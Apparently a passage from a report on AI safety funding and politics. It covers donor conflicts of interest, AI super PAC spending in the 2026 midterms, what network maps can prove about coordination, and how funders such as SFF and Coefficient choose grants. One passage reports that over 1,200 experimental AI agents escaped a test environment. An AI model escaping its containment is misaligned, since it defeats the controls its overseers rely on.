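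Nobody knows whether they will. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, the share price may fall, and much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare. The company is also setting up its own fund with 5 per cent of its shares. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that this fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving, which rules out much of the advocacy about AI law.

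Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. The October rule would do little to address this, because it covers shares that Coefficient gets by investing. A policy group that wanted strict limits on Anthropic could end up applying to a funder whose largest new donors made their fortunes at the company and might give less if its shares fell.

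The other channel is the OpenAI Foundation, where the conflict of interest is plainer. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, runs the foundation's programme on AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models. The foundation has no application process for AI safety work. By 1 November it had not published the list of grants it had promised in June, so outsiders could not check whether it had funded any critics of OpenAI.

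Astralis has chosen a stricter policy and takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments, or political parties active in AI policy. It has well over a dozen donors, and none of them dominates. The policy should make its grantees more credible when they argue with a company or a ministry. It probably matters most for work on oversight of AI companies, which Astralis is still planning. But the policy also rules out what may soon be the largest source of new donations. Manifund's description of it doesn't mention people who own AI shares without working for the companies, so it may not exclude all of the industry's money.

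The Next Web points out that the money from founders' shares, employees' shares and company budgets all comes from the same few companies. This affects how much money there is as well as how independent it is. A crash in AI shares would reduce donations to many safety organisations at once, possibly just as failing companies were cutting their own safety teams.

### Do funders steer the field?

Large funders inevitably influence which work gets done, and they mostly don't deny it. Their main defence is that nobody else would pay in time. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor that guardrails for AI are a natural job for philanthropy, because governments move more slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. Observer quotes Tuna making a related argument, that companies have strong incentives to make AI powerful but no comparable incentive to make sure people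 deploy it safely.

These are good reasons for philanthropists to fund the work, but they do not justify one couple supplying so much of the money. Coefficient's response is to bring in other donors, and it explains in Stanford Social Innovation Review that it changed its name partly to signal its growing work with them. More donors would make the field's income more secure, but if Coefficient's staff still recommend the grants, the same people will choose the projects.

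Coefficient Giving also requires its staff to disclose gifts from grantees worth more than $50 and to get approval before taking outside payments. These rules cover favours to individuals, but they don't address the risk that a think tank will soften a report because nearly all its income comes from one source.

A funder can shape a field for decades through the people it trains. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* presents the success of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, as an achievement. MATS admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and over 80 per cent of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. They make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes. A critic could cite the same figures as evidence that one funder's view of the problem has spread too far.

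In its 2023 review, the European AI & Society Fund warned that policymakers might mistake the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme AI risks, for the voice of civil society. It also described the institute as largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation. The worry about representation is reasonable, but the funding description was probably out of date. The institute had received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665m in 2021, far more than the $10m that Musk gave in 2015. Good grant records let both sides of such a dispute check who paid.

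Grant records are less useful for proving that a funder has changed what people work on, because they contain only successful applications. A group that drops a project it expects Coefficient to dislike leaves no record. Rejections would be better evidence, but few funders publish anything about them. One exception is grantmaking.ai, a small programme housed at Manifund, which disclosed that it received 581 applications for its first $1m and funded 33. If large funders published similar counts by topic, researchers could at least see whether governance proposals are rejected more often than technical ones, or whether few people submit them.

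## Political disclosures and network maps: tracing influence

Foundations mostly decide which grants to publish, but political campaigns in the United States, and many of the groups that spend money on elections, must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which puts the reports online. Anyone can therefore look up who is paying to elect or defeat the legislators who will vote on AI. In the midterm congressional elections of 3 November 2026, two rival networks with money from AI companies, executives and investors spent more than $110m between them.

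### What each kind of filing shows

A gift to a candidate's own campaign is called hard money. An individual can give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary, in which a party chooses its nominee, and another $3,500 for the general election. Companies may not give to federal candidates, but they can run political action committees (PACs) that collect limited donations from staff and pass them on.

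A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums, but it can't give money to a candidate or plan its advertising with the campaign, and it has to disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby and do some election work without naming its donors. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor, and the people who supplied the money stay anonymous.

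Under separate rules for lobbying, a company's lobbyists report every quarter roughly how much it spent, which bills or subjects they worked on, and which chamber of Congress or agency they contacted. They do not have to report which officials they met or what they asked for. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats lobbying as a continuation of election spending, since donors can press their case once the winners take office. Lobbying filings alone will rarely show whether those donors succeeded.

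### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces its approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to punish critics and reward allies in both parties. Public First, which started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, supports stricter safeguards.

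| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm, $50m; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25m | Anthropic, $40m |
| Money raised | $80.8m by its super PACs | $80m by its nonprofit |
| Super PACs | Leading the Future, Think Big (for Democrats), American Mission (for Republicans), Building the Future | Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), Defending Our Values (for Republicans) |
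| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Spending | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The donation amounts come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The totals raised come from Citation Needed, Molly White's tracker of tech money, and from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Spending and results come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, which appeared while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

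Several larger figures for Leading the Future have circulated. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140m, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The super PACs' filings show a little over half of that. Some of the rest may have gone to the nonprofit, and some never arrived because the Brockmans backed out of giving a second $25m.

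*AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) attributes a figure of $125m for late 2025 to official filings, but HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) puts the main committee's filing for that year at $50.3m. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* gives about $125.8m up to late October 2026. That total appears to count the same $50m twice, once under the firm Andreessen Horowitz and once under its two founders. Without the duplicate, the total is about $76m, which matches the FEC data in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*.

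Leading the Future passed $47m of this to other committees, so adding their spending to its own would count that money twice.

The two spending totals in the table are not strictly comparable either. Public First's figure is self-reported, and both totals probably include overheads, state contests or issue advertising. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that White's tracker counted only $79m in House and Senate races for all AI super PACs combined.

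Other groups do not clearly belong to either side. Meta planned to spend $65m on state elections through its own committees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, opposes industry-backed candidates. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, spent about $1m on a losing Republican Senate campaign in Michigan.

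### What the spending achieved

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races and Public First's won 59 per cent, but these rates are poor evidence of the money's effect. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. If 36 of its 48 candidates had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the other 12 had an even chance, they would win about 40 seats on average, or 84 per cent, without any help (36 × 0.95 + 12 × 0.5 = 40.2).

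*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes small gifts to near-certain winners as a deliberate strategy among crypto and AI groups, because they buy goodwill and improve a group's record. The side these groups favoured lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. Most of the money spent on the losing side came from crypto, though, including more than $64m on one Senate race in Ohio.

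The AI industry's largest bet on a competitive general election race also failed. Two super PACs in Leading the Future's network spent $4.8m to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler point out in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Hostility to data centres may well have hurt Graham, but Republicans also lost apparently safe seats in other states, so the race is not a clean test of how AI money affects elections.

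The most expensive fight over AI was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Groups on the safety side spent $19m to help him and Leading the Future spent $8m to stop him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and won 39 per cent of the vote. Leading the Future's $8m can hardly explain the defeat by itself, since the safety groups spent more than twice as much supporting Bores.

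Leading the Future lost donor support after the victory. Pushback from OpenAI's employees after this race led Brockman to withdraw his second donation, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, later said he would not give again. The two networks were much more cautious in the general election. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's count.

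Donations do not determine how a politician will vote. Leading the Future spent more than $2m to support Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Its advertising also gave voters little reason to think about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for fighting Trump's MAGA movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". McAdams won and now wants federal guardrails for AI.

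Leading the Future's spending may still have been useful, because opponents of a regulation bill need far fewer allies to block it than Public First needs to pass it. A bill has to pass both houses and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. Public First's gains are partly in expertise, since it helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws.

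### Gifts from company employees

Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* uses FEC data to track direct donations to campaigns from AI companies' staff. By the end of March 2026, the data listed 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, so only about 70 people gave, and the three largest donors accounted for nearly a third of the total. Bores received $186,000 and Wiener more than $110,000. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations worth more than $300,000.

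These sums are small compared with a super PAC's budget. But a campaign can spend hard money on whatever it needs most, including staff and rallies, whereas a super PAC has to guess what would help.

Anthropic said its employees donate as private citizens. That is plausible even though many of them chose the same candidates. Colleagues with similar worries would tend to make similar choices, and posts on a public forum had urged readers to support some of these candidates.

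The data omits donors whose gifts total less than $200, but this probably matters little here, since even 500 more employees giving $199 each would add less than $100,000. Incorrect employer listings are a bigger problem. One person was listed as an OpenAI employee on $17,500 of donations, nearly 6 per cent of OpenAI's total, despite having left for Anthropic in 2024. Searching by employer also misses donations from spouses and former staff.

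### Donors and payees who stay hidden

Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculates a minimum for the anonymous money on the safety side. By the spring of 2026, Public First Action had sent $5.5m to its affiliated super PACs. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had given $20m on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. If Public First Action kept to that condition, at least $5.5m must have come from other donors. The group declined to comment on who they were.

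In the second quarter the nonprofit gave nearly $10m to the super PAC that spent heavily on Bores, bringing the total to about $15m by the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Anthropic's condition is also weaker than it looks. If Anthropic pays for Public First Action's salaries, polling and issue advertising, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

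Some supporters gave directly to the super PACs, so they appear by name. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave $1m to the network. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that using a nonprofit to keep some donors anonymous "seems pretty standard". The practice is fairly standard, but it fits poorly with the group's first policy priority, which is accountability and transparency.

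Leading the Future discloses its super PACs' donors, but their suppliers are harder to identify. In May, Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big were hiding their suppliers behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). The complaint alleges that more than 90 per cent of their spending went through new Delaware companies with no public presence, according to Birnbaum's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, puts the sum at more than $30m. Without the suppliers' names, outsiders cannot check whether two supposedly separate groups hired the same consultants.

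The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, does not name its donors. Its spending is partly visible because television stations file details of its advertisements with the Federal Communications Commission. DeSmog used those files to find $2.5m of advertisements in Ohio that praised data centres without endorsing a candidate. Researchers who look only at Federal Election Commission records will miss such spending.

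### Maps of people and money

Network maps combine such records with data on grants, jobs and board seats to show who is connected to whom. In October 2023 Politico published an influential one, reporting that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices, committees and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from present harms, such as biased algorithms, to distant catastrophes, and would steer Congress towards licensing rules that might suit the leading companies.

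A salary ties a fellow closely to the funder that pays it, and a fellow in a senator's office has access that most advocates lack. But the fellows worked for the offices that hosted them, and grant records don't show who set their tasks or whether their advice changed a bill.

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, mapped a much larger network in October 2026, alleging that effective altruists had carried out a premeditated effort to win support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. Its account begins on 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental agents had escaped a test environment. Within a week, two members of Congress had introduced bills, and 1,300 employees of leading developers had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow automated AI development. The research groups METR and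 Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident in August. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic, and days later Amodei called for limits on the pace of development.

The newspaper connects the people involved through past jobs, grants, donations, forum accounts, a marriage and former romances. Some of the links are sound. Coefficient Giving really is a large funder of Redwood Research, for example. Others are weaker than they look:

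- Page Hedley helps lead Guidelight AI Standards, one of two nonprofits that helped organise the letter, and worked at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. The article adds that Longview received $17.9m from FTX's charitable fund. But FTX collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley's time there.
- Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, gave money to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which the article traces through Public First to Anthropic. Anthropic supplied about half of that nonprofit's money, and not for elections. The donation shows only that Adler and Anthropic supported the same cause.
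- The article describes Jaan Tallinn as the founder and leader of the Future of Life Institute, which funds Encode AI, the other nonprofit behind the letter. Tallinn is one of several co-founders, and the physicist Max Tegmark was its president for many years.
- Anthropic ranks first or second among contributors to the two members of Congress. Since companies can't give to candidates, such rankings add up gifts from employees and company PACs.

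The article doesn't quote a reply from anyone it names. It also doesn't mention that Hedley and Adler both used to work at OpenAI, which explains their contacts among the developers' staff better than a shared donor does.

Its best evidence is about timing. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he used a new account with no followers to announce his resignation. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. Coxon must have arranged the interview beforehand, and the other two probably knew what was coming. This is fairly good evidence that several people planned the publicity for one resignation, but not that they planned the bills, the letter or the August investigation.

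Speed alone is weak evidence of a common plan, because people who have prepared separately also react quickly to a crisis, as Carter did in 1991. The article also notes that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. Some of them may have seen it in advance, but membership of an effective altruist circle does not explain why Musk, who had been fighting OpenAI in court, took the same side.

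### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and the Midas Project, a small watchdog, to find out whether Elon Musk was funding or directing them. It issued the subpoenas as part of a lawsuit Musk had filed alleging that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, which raised fair questions about who was behind the group.

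The nonprofits objected mainly to how much OpenAI asked for. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena that also demanded private messages about a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Both denied being funded by Musk and regarded the demands as intimidation.

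A network map could have linked Encode to Musk through his 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute, but a gift from ten years earlier could not show that he had anything to do with Encode's brief. OpenAI was right that communications would be better evidence. However, answering a demand for them is expensive for a small group and exposes people who contacted it in confidence.

### When a link is evidence of coordination

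Two groups with the same funder have access to the same money and probably share some aims. Coordination means that they discussed what to do, or that somebody decided for both of them. Evidence of coordination would be messages, shared drafts, contracts, a common manager or testimony from someone involved.

In a field with one dominant donor, a shared funder is especially weak evidence that two groups are coordinated. If Coefficient Giving funded 70 per cent of AI safety groups, two groups picked at random would both have its money about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Even if coordinated groups always shared a funder, finding one would only about double the odds that a particular pair is coordinated, raising a 10 per cent chance to about 18 per cent. Another 20 links of this kind would add little evidence, because most of them result from the same donor's dominance.

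Groups with the same funder can also disagree in public. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient, whose employees have donated to Bores and Wiener, but it criticised Public First for hiding its donors.

The committees within each of the two election networks clearly coordinate, since they pass money to one another and present themselves as affiliates. The networks' relations with AI companies are harder to establish. Anthropic gave money as a company and set conditions on it, so it must have communicated with Public First, but this does not show that it chose any candidates. Brockman's donation is weaker evidence about OpenAI, which says he gave in a personal capacity. Critics reasonably ask whether OpenAI's public support for safety rules is sincere when its president funds a group that opposes strict ones, but his donation cannot show that OpenAI directs the group.

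Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* reports that the watchdog The Midas Project identified more than 80 right-wing influencers who had probably taken money to promote pro-industry articles. Links in their posts led to campaigns run through one marketing company, Urban Legend, and one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Such links are better evidence than a common donor, because somebody has to set them up for a particular campaign. But there is no conclusive evidence that Nvidia was involved. It stood to gain from posts in favour of selling chips to China, but that shows only a common interest.

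Coordination has a narrower meaning in election law, and the safety side faces questions about it too. Transformer reports that an accountability group raised concerns about illegal coordination between Bores's campaign and DREAM NYC, a super PAC that supported him, because it saw close ties between them. Those ties are a good reason to examine the two groups' messages and contracts, but they do not prove that anyone broke the law.

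The Stanford Review's method would implicate the newspaper itself. Peter Thiel co-founded it and Joe Lonsdale once edited it. The two later co-founded the software company Palantir, and Lonsdale is one of Leading the Future's backers. An article that casts doubt on the people calling for AI regulation also suits that network. None of this is evidence that Lonsdale or Leading the Future had any part in the article.

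## From maps to projects: how funders and founders choose

A donor who has mapped the funding and contacts in a field still has to decide what to pay for. If nobody advises a particular regulator on AI, the donor has to estimate how much an adviser would improve the regulator's decisions, whether officials would listen, and what else the money could achieve. Landscape research supplies some of the facts for these estimates, but the rest is judgement, so funders who have read the same reports can reasonably choose different projects.

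### The usual criteria

Funders in this field commonly compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Longterm Wiki, for example, reports that Coefficient Giving evaluates causes this way. Solving an important problem would do a lot of good, and extra effort on a tractable one makes good progress. Some people combine the criteria in a formula:

good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

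Current spending affects only the last term. Adding $1m to a field that spends $2m a year raises its resources by 50 per cent, while adding it to a field that spends $200m raises them by 0.5 per cent. If the two fields are equally important and tractable, the money does 100 times as much good in the smaller one. The last term is infinite for an area with no funding, so the formula cannot give a sensible estimate for the empty areas that landscape research is meant to find.

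Many funders and founders add a fourth criterion, fit, or how well placed they are to do the work themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* notes that billionaires already fund most of the obvious AI safety causes, but some partisan groups, and especially candidates, cannot take certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. Someone with $3,500 to give may therefore do more good by supporting a candidate, which a foundation cannot do, than by adding to a think tank's budget.

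Neglectedness is misleading when an area is empty for a good reason. Suppose that 30 per cent of new project ideas are worth funding, and that a funder who studies ideas closely funds 80 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. An unstudied idea then has a 30 per cent chance of being good, while an idea that one funder has studied and declined has about a 9 per cent chance (0.06 / 0.69). Few funders publish rejections, so the two ideas look the same in a grants database.

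An area can also be empty because each funder is waiting for another to pay. If that is the only reason, the gap is a real opportunity. Lightcone Commons points out that investors want to be first into a good company because they get more shares for their money, while donors want to be last so they can save their money for causes that only they care about. It proposes splitting the cost of a project among the funders who want it, in proportion to how much each gives in that round.

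It is often hard to tell which explanation applies. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) says grassroots advocacy is arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Most of the article's descriptions of advocacy groups were written by the groups themselves, nobody independently verified their claims, and Gates founded one such group. Legal limits on political spending by foundations could explain part of the shortage. But Gates reports the same shortage among ordinary charities, which foundations are free to support. Some large funders have therefore probably considered this work and decided against it, and a new donor should ask them why.

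### When success might do harm

These criteria assume that solving the problem would be good, which is in doubt under sign uncertainty. Muehlhauser showed how much this matters by comparing two imaginary grants of $1m. The first has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. The second has the same chance of success but also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, which halves its expected value to 20 units, or one for every $50,000.

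Open Philanthropy was willing to back long shots, hoping a few would succeed spectacularly. Muehlhauser's example shows why that approach can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing but far fewer that do harm. He had also been unsure whether a grant would do good or harm ("sign uncertainty") more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other areas, such as technical alignment research.

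Before pursuing a goal, a funder can sometimes pay for research into whether achieving it would do good or harm. If a goal has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +100 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth -80, its expected value is 28 (0.6 × 100 - 0.4 × 80). If the funder could learn beforehand which it was, they would go ahead only in the good case, for an expected value of 60 (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0). The research is therefore worth up to 32, more than the 28 the goal was worth without it.

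The figure of 32 assumes that the research is always right, that it arrives before the funder has to decide, and that waiting costs nothing. The funder must also be willing to follow the result, and the original probabilities must be sensible. Dropping just the first assumption makes a large difference:

| How often the research is right | Expected value with research | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|
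| Always | 60 | 32 |
| 80 per cent of the time | 41.6 | 13.6 |
| 70 per cent of the time | 32.4 | 4.4 |
| 65 per cent of the time | 28 | 0 |

In the last row, the research is still more accurate than a coin toss, but it has no value to the funder. An unfavourable result would lower the funder's confidence in the goal without making the goal's expected value negative, so the funder would go ahead whatever the researchers found. This may be true of much strategy research, since Muehlhauser doubted that several years of attempts had made the field's goals much clearer.

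Research also loses value when it arrives late. Even if a study is certain to be right, the funder should skip it if the opportunity has more than about a 53 per cent chance of disappearing before the study is finished, because 47 per cent of 60 is only about 28. Dickens has a similar worry, that an answer on how to govern AI will come too late to use. A quick and fairly accurate study can therefore be a better purchase than a thorough one.

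### The minimum return, and what to fund below it

Funders set a minimum return, or bar, because money spent on one grant could do good elsewhere. A grant with a positive expected value can therefore still fall short. In Muehlhauser's example, a funder that required at least one unit of benefit for every $40,000 would accept the first grant and reject the second.

Open Philanthropy traditionally looked for benefits worth at least 100 times what it spent, although in 2020 it was still working out what bar to use for grants aimed at the very long term. Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing teams now require 1,000 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, quotes Coefficient's Dylan Matthews applying this bar to the Jones Act, a century-old law that restricts shipping between US ports. Matthews calculates that Coefficient would spend $1.7m for a 1 per cent chance of getting the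 law repealed ten years early. This implies that ten years without the law would be worth about 170 billion of Coefficient's units of benefit ($1.7m × 1,000 / 0.01).

Economists can estimate how many voyages the Jones Act prevents and what those voyages would be worth. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a policy such as an AI licensing law, which might raise or lower catastrophic risk. A bar of 1,000 looks precise in both cases but is much more useful for the Jones Act.

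The bar also affects the value of research. In the earlier example, the funder would do nothing if the goal turned out to be harmful. Suppose instead that the same money would produce 40 units elsewhere. Without research, the funder should choose that alternative, because the goal has an expected value of only 28. With perfect research, the funder can expect 76 (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40), so the research is worth 36. Good alternatives can thus make a doubtful goal more worth studying, even though they make it less attractive to fund straight away.

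In 2020, few goals in AI governance clearly passed the test, so Open Philanthropy mostly funded work that might be useful whichever goals turned out to be right. It paid for research on how AI might develop and which goals would help, scholarships and career advice, and better-informed advice for governments and companies. It also supported a few goals it had come to believe in, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems. Berger and Oehlsen add that the foundation gave grantees a lot of freedom and knowingly funded people who disagreed about the risks and the remedies.

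A trained specialist can help with a treaty, a liability law or a company's safety policy, so a scholarship keeps more of its value than a campaign does if the funder later changes its mind. But funding a scholarship could also do harm, because the specialist may take a job that speeds up AI development or may promote a harmful policy more effectively than an amateur could. It also helps only if someone eventually chooses a goal, and a funder could spend a decade creating options without using any of them. Muehlhauser listed several pieces of work that had probably improved the prospects for transformative AI, but presumed that each had helped only very slightly, typically with some doubt about whether it had helped or harmed.

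### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes unusually detailed figures on how individual opinions become grants. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains the method, called the S-process (the S stands for "simulation"). The funder chooses several recommenders to evaluate applications. For each application, a recommender states how valuable the first dollar would be and how quickly the value of each further dollar falls, a schedule economists call a marginal utility function. Recommenders discuss the applications and can revise their schedules.

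In a hypothetical example, a recommender values the first $100,000 for a legal clinic at 10 points per dollar and the next $100,000 at 4. For a training course, the values are 6 and 3. With $200,000 to allocate, the recommender would give $100,000 to each. If a colleague has already funded the first $100,000 of the course, the recommender would give all $200,000 to the clinic, because the clinic's second $100,000 is worth 4 points per dollar and the course's is worth only 3.

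The funder fills in similar schedules for the recommenders, stating how valuable it would be for each to direct a first sum of money, then a further sum, and so on. Software simulates many ways of dividing the money among them. In 2025 the funder, Jaan Tallinn, could also adjust the final amounts.

This differs from ranking projects by average score. If the second recommender thinks the clinic is worthless, its average for the first $100,000 is only 5, and a committee would prefer a project that both rate at 6. But in the S-process, the first recommender can fund the clinic alone. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* confirms that the process is meant to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund. SFF has since softened this effect with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated extra recommender that uses everyone's average.

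The design gives unusual ideas a chance of funding that a committee might deny them, but it is risky when it is unclear whether a project would help or harm. If each of 12 recommenders independently had a 10 per cent chance of backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 72 per cent (1 - 0.9¹²). Discussion should lower that figure, and the funder can step in, but the basic process gives an enthusiast more influence than a sceptic.

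Since 2024, SFF has run two specialised tracks, each with its own recommenders, for values it calls freedom and fairness. The table compares its advance estimates with the recommendations that followed. The 2026 results come from Manifund.

| Source of the recommendations | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6-12m | $14.97m | $10-20m | $13.49m |
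| Freedom Track | $2-4m | $13.99m | $2-4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | $2-4m | $1.80m | $2-4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | $3.58m | None | $10.40m |
| Total | $10-20m | $34.33m | $14-28m | $63.13m |

The 2026 round recommended 115 grants. Almost all the growth came from a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz, since Tallinn's share was $34.10m, about the same as the year before. The Freedom Track received at least seven times its estimate, having also greatly exceeded its estimate in 2025.

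All recommenders can evaluate applications from every track, so these totals do not mean that half the money went to projects about freedom. In 2025 the Freedom Track's three recommenders directed $13.99m, but applications aimed at freedom alone received only $1.11m and those aimed at both freedom and fairness $10.71m. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety nonprofit, was recommended for $1.607m, of which $1.561m came from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the six Main Track recommenders. The choice of recommenders can matter more to an applicant than any general finding about which areas lack money.

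The 2026 round also led to a dispute. In September Ethan Ashkie, head of the company that runs the process, said it had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators" and delays. The company had not gone ahead with some applications that evaluators wanted to fund, saying it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October SFF withdrew one researcher's recommendation because of his public statements.

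SFF responded to the problems by inviting nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion on a grant, or abstain. SFF says the panel only advises, and that earlier messages from SFF wrongly suggested it could veto grants. The panel is a sensible correction to a process that favours enthusiasm, because it gives sceptics a formal way to warn the funder. Publishing how often the funders followed the panel's advice would show whether it affects their decisions.

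The S-process turns recommenders' judgements into exact sums of money, but those judgements are often hurried. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) says he worked well beyond the required hours as a recommender and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. He writes that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable." Landscape research could help most here, by giving recommenders facts about who else works on a problem, but only if it is short enough to read.

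### Project Tailwind and the organisations it wants

SFF mostly chooses among applications, whereas Coefficient Giving also tries to get missing organisations started. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders to start organisations that reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The project's home page, *Project Tailwind* (2026), refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Coefficient published a list of initiatives it would like to fund, which Astral Codex Ten describes as technical AI safety and the infrastructure around it. Founders may also propose their own ideas.

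Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* identifies the gaps by comparing AI with other industries whose failures can cause serious harm:

- Aviation has certification authorities and incident investigators.
- Medicine has regulators of clinical trials and systems that watch for outbreaks of disease.
- Finance has independent auditors and deposit insurance.

According to Coefficient, people have only recently started to build anything like this for AI. Comparing AI with other industries is a quick way to find missing functions, because it starts from what has worked elsewhere instead of from what AI safety groups already do. But aviation authorities can ground an aircraft and financial regulators can require an audit, while a new nonprofit that develops a test for AI models cannot make a company take it. For each institution borrowed from another industry, a founder needs to know which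 government, insurer or customer would act on its findings.

The money comes in three stages. Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2m pay for 9 to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team. Seed grants of $2m to $20m pay for the launch and growth of an organisation over 18 to 36 months. Scale grants start at $20m and can exceed $200m. They go either to new organisations with outstanding founding teams or to organisations with strong track records.

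Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises founders to talk to anyone who may already be working on the problem, and suggests doing so at the pre-seed stage. Some projects belong in an existing organisation, which may have the expertise, relationships or scarce resources they need, and Coefficient is willing to fund a new team there instead. It therefore treats its list as a set of guesses that founders should check. This is sound because a founder who spends three months on one gap will learn things that people surveying the whole field did not have time to find out.

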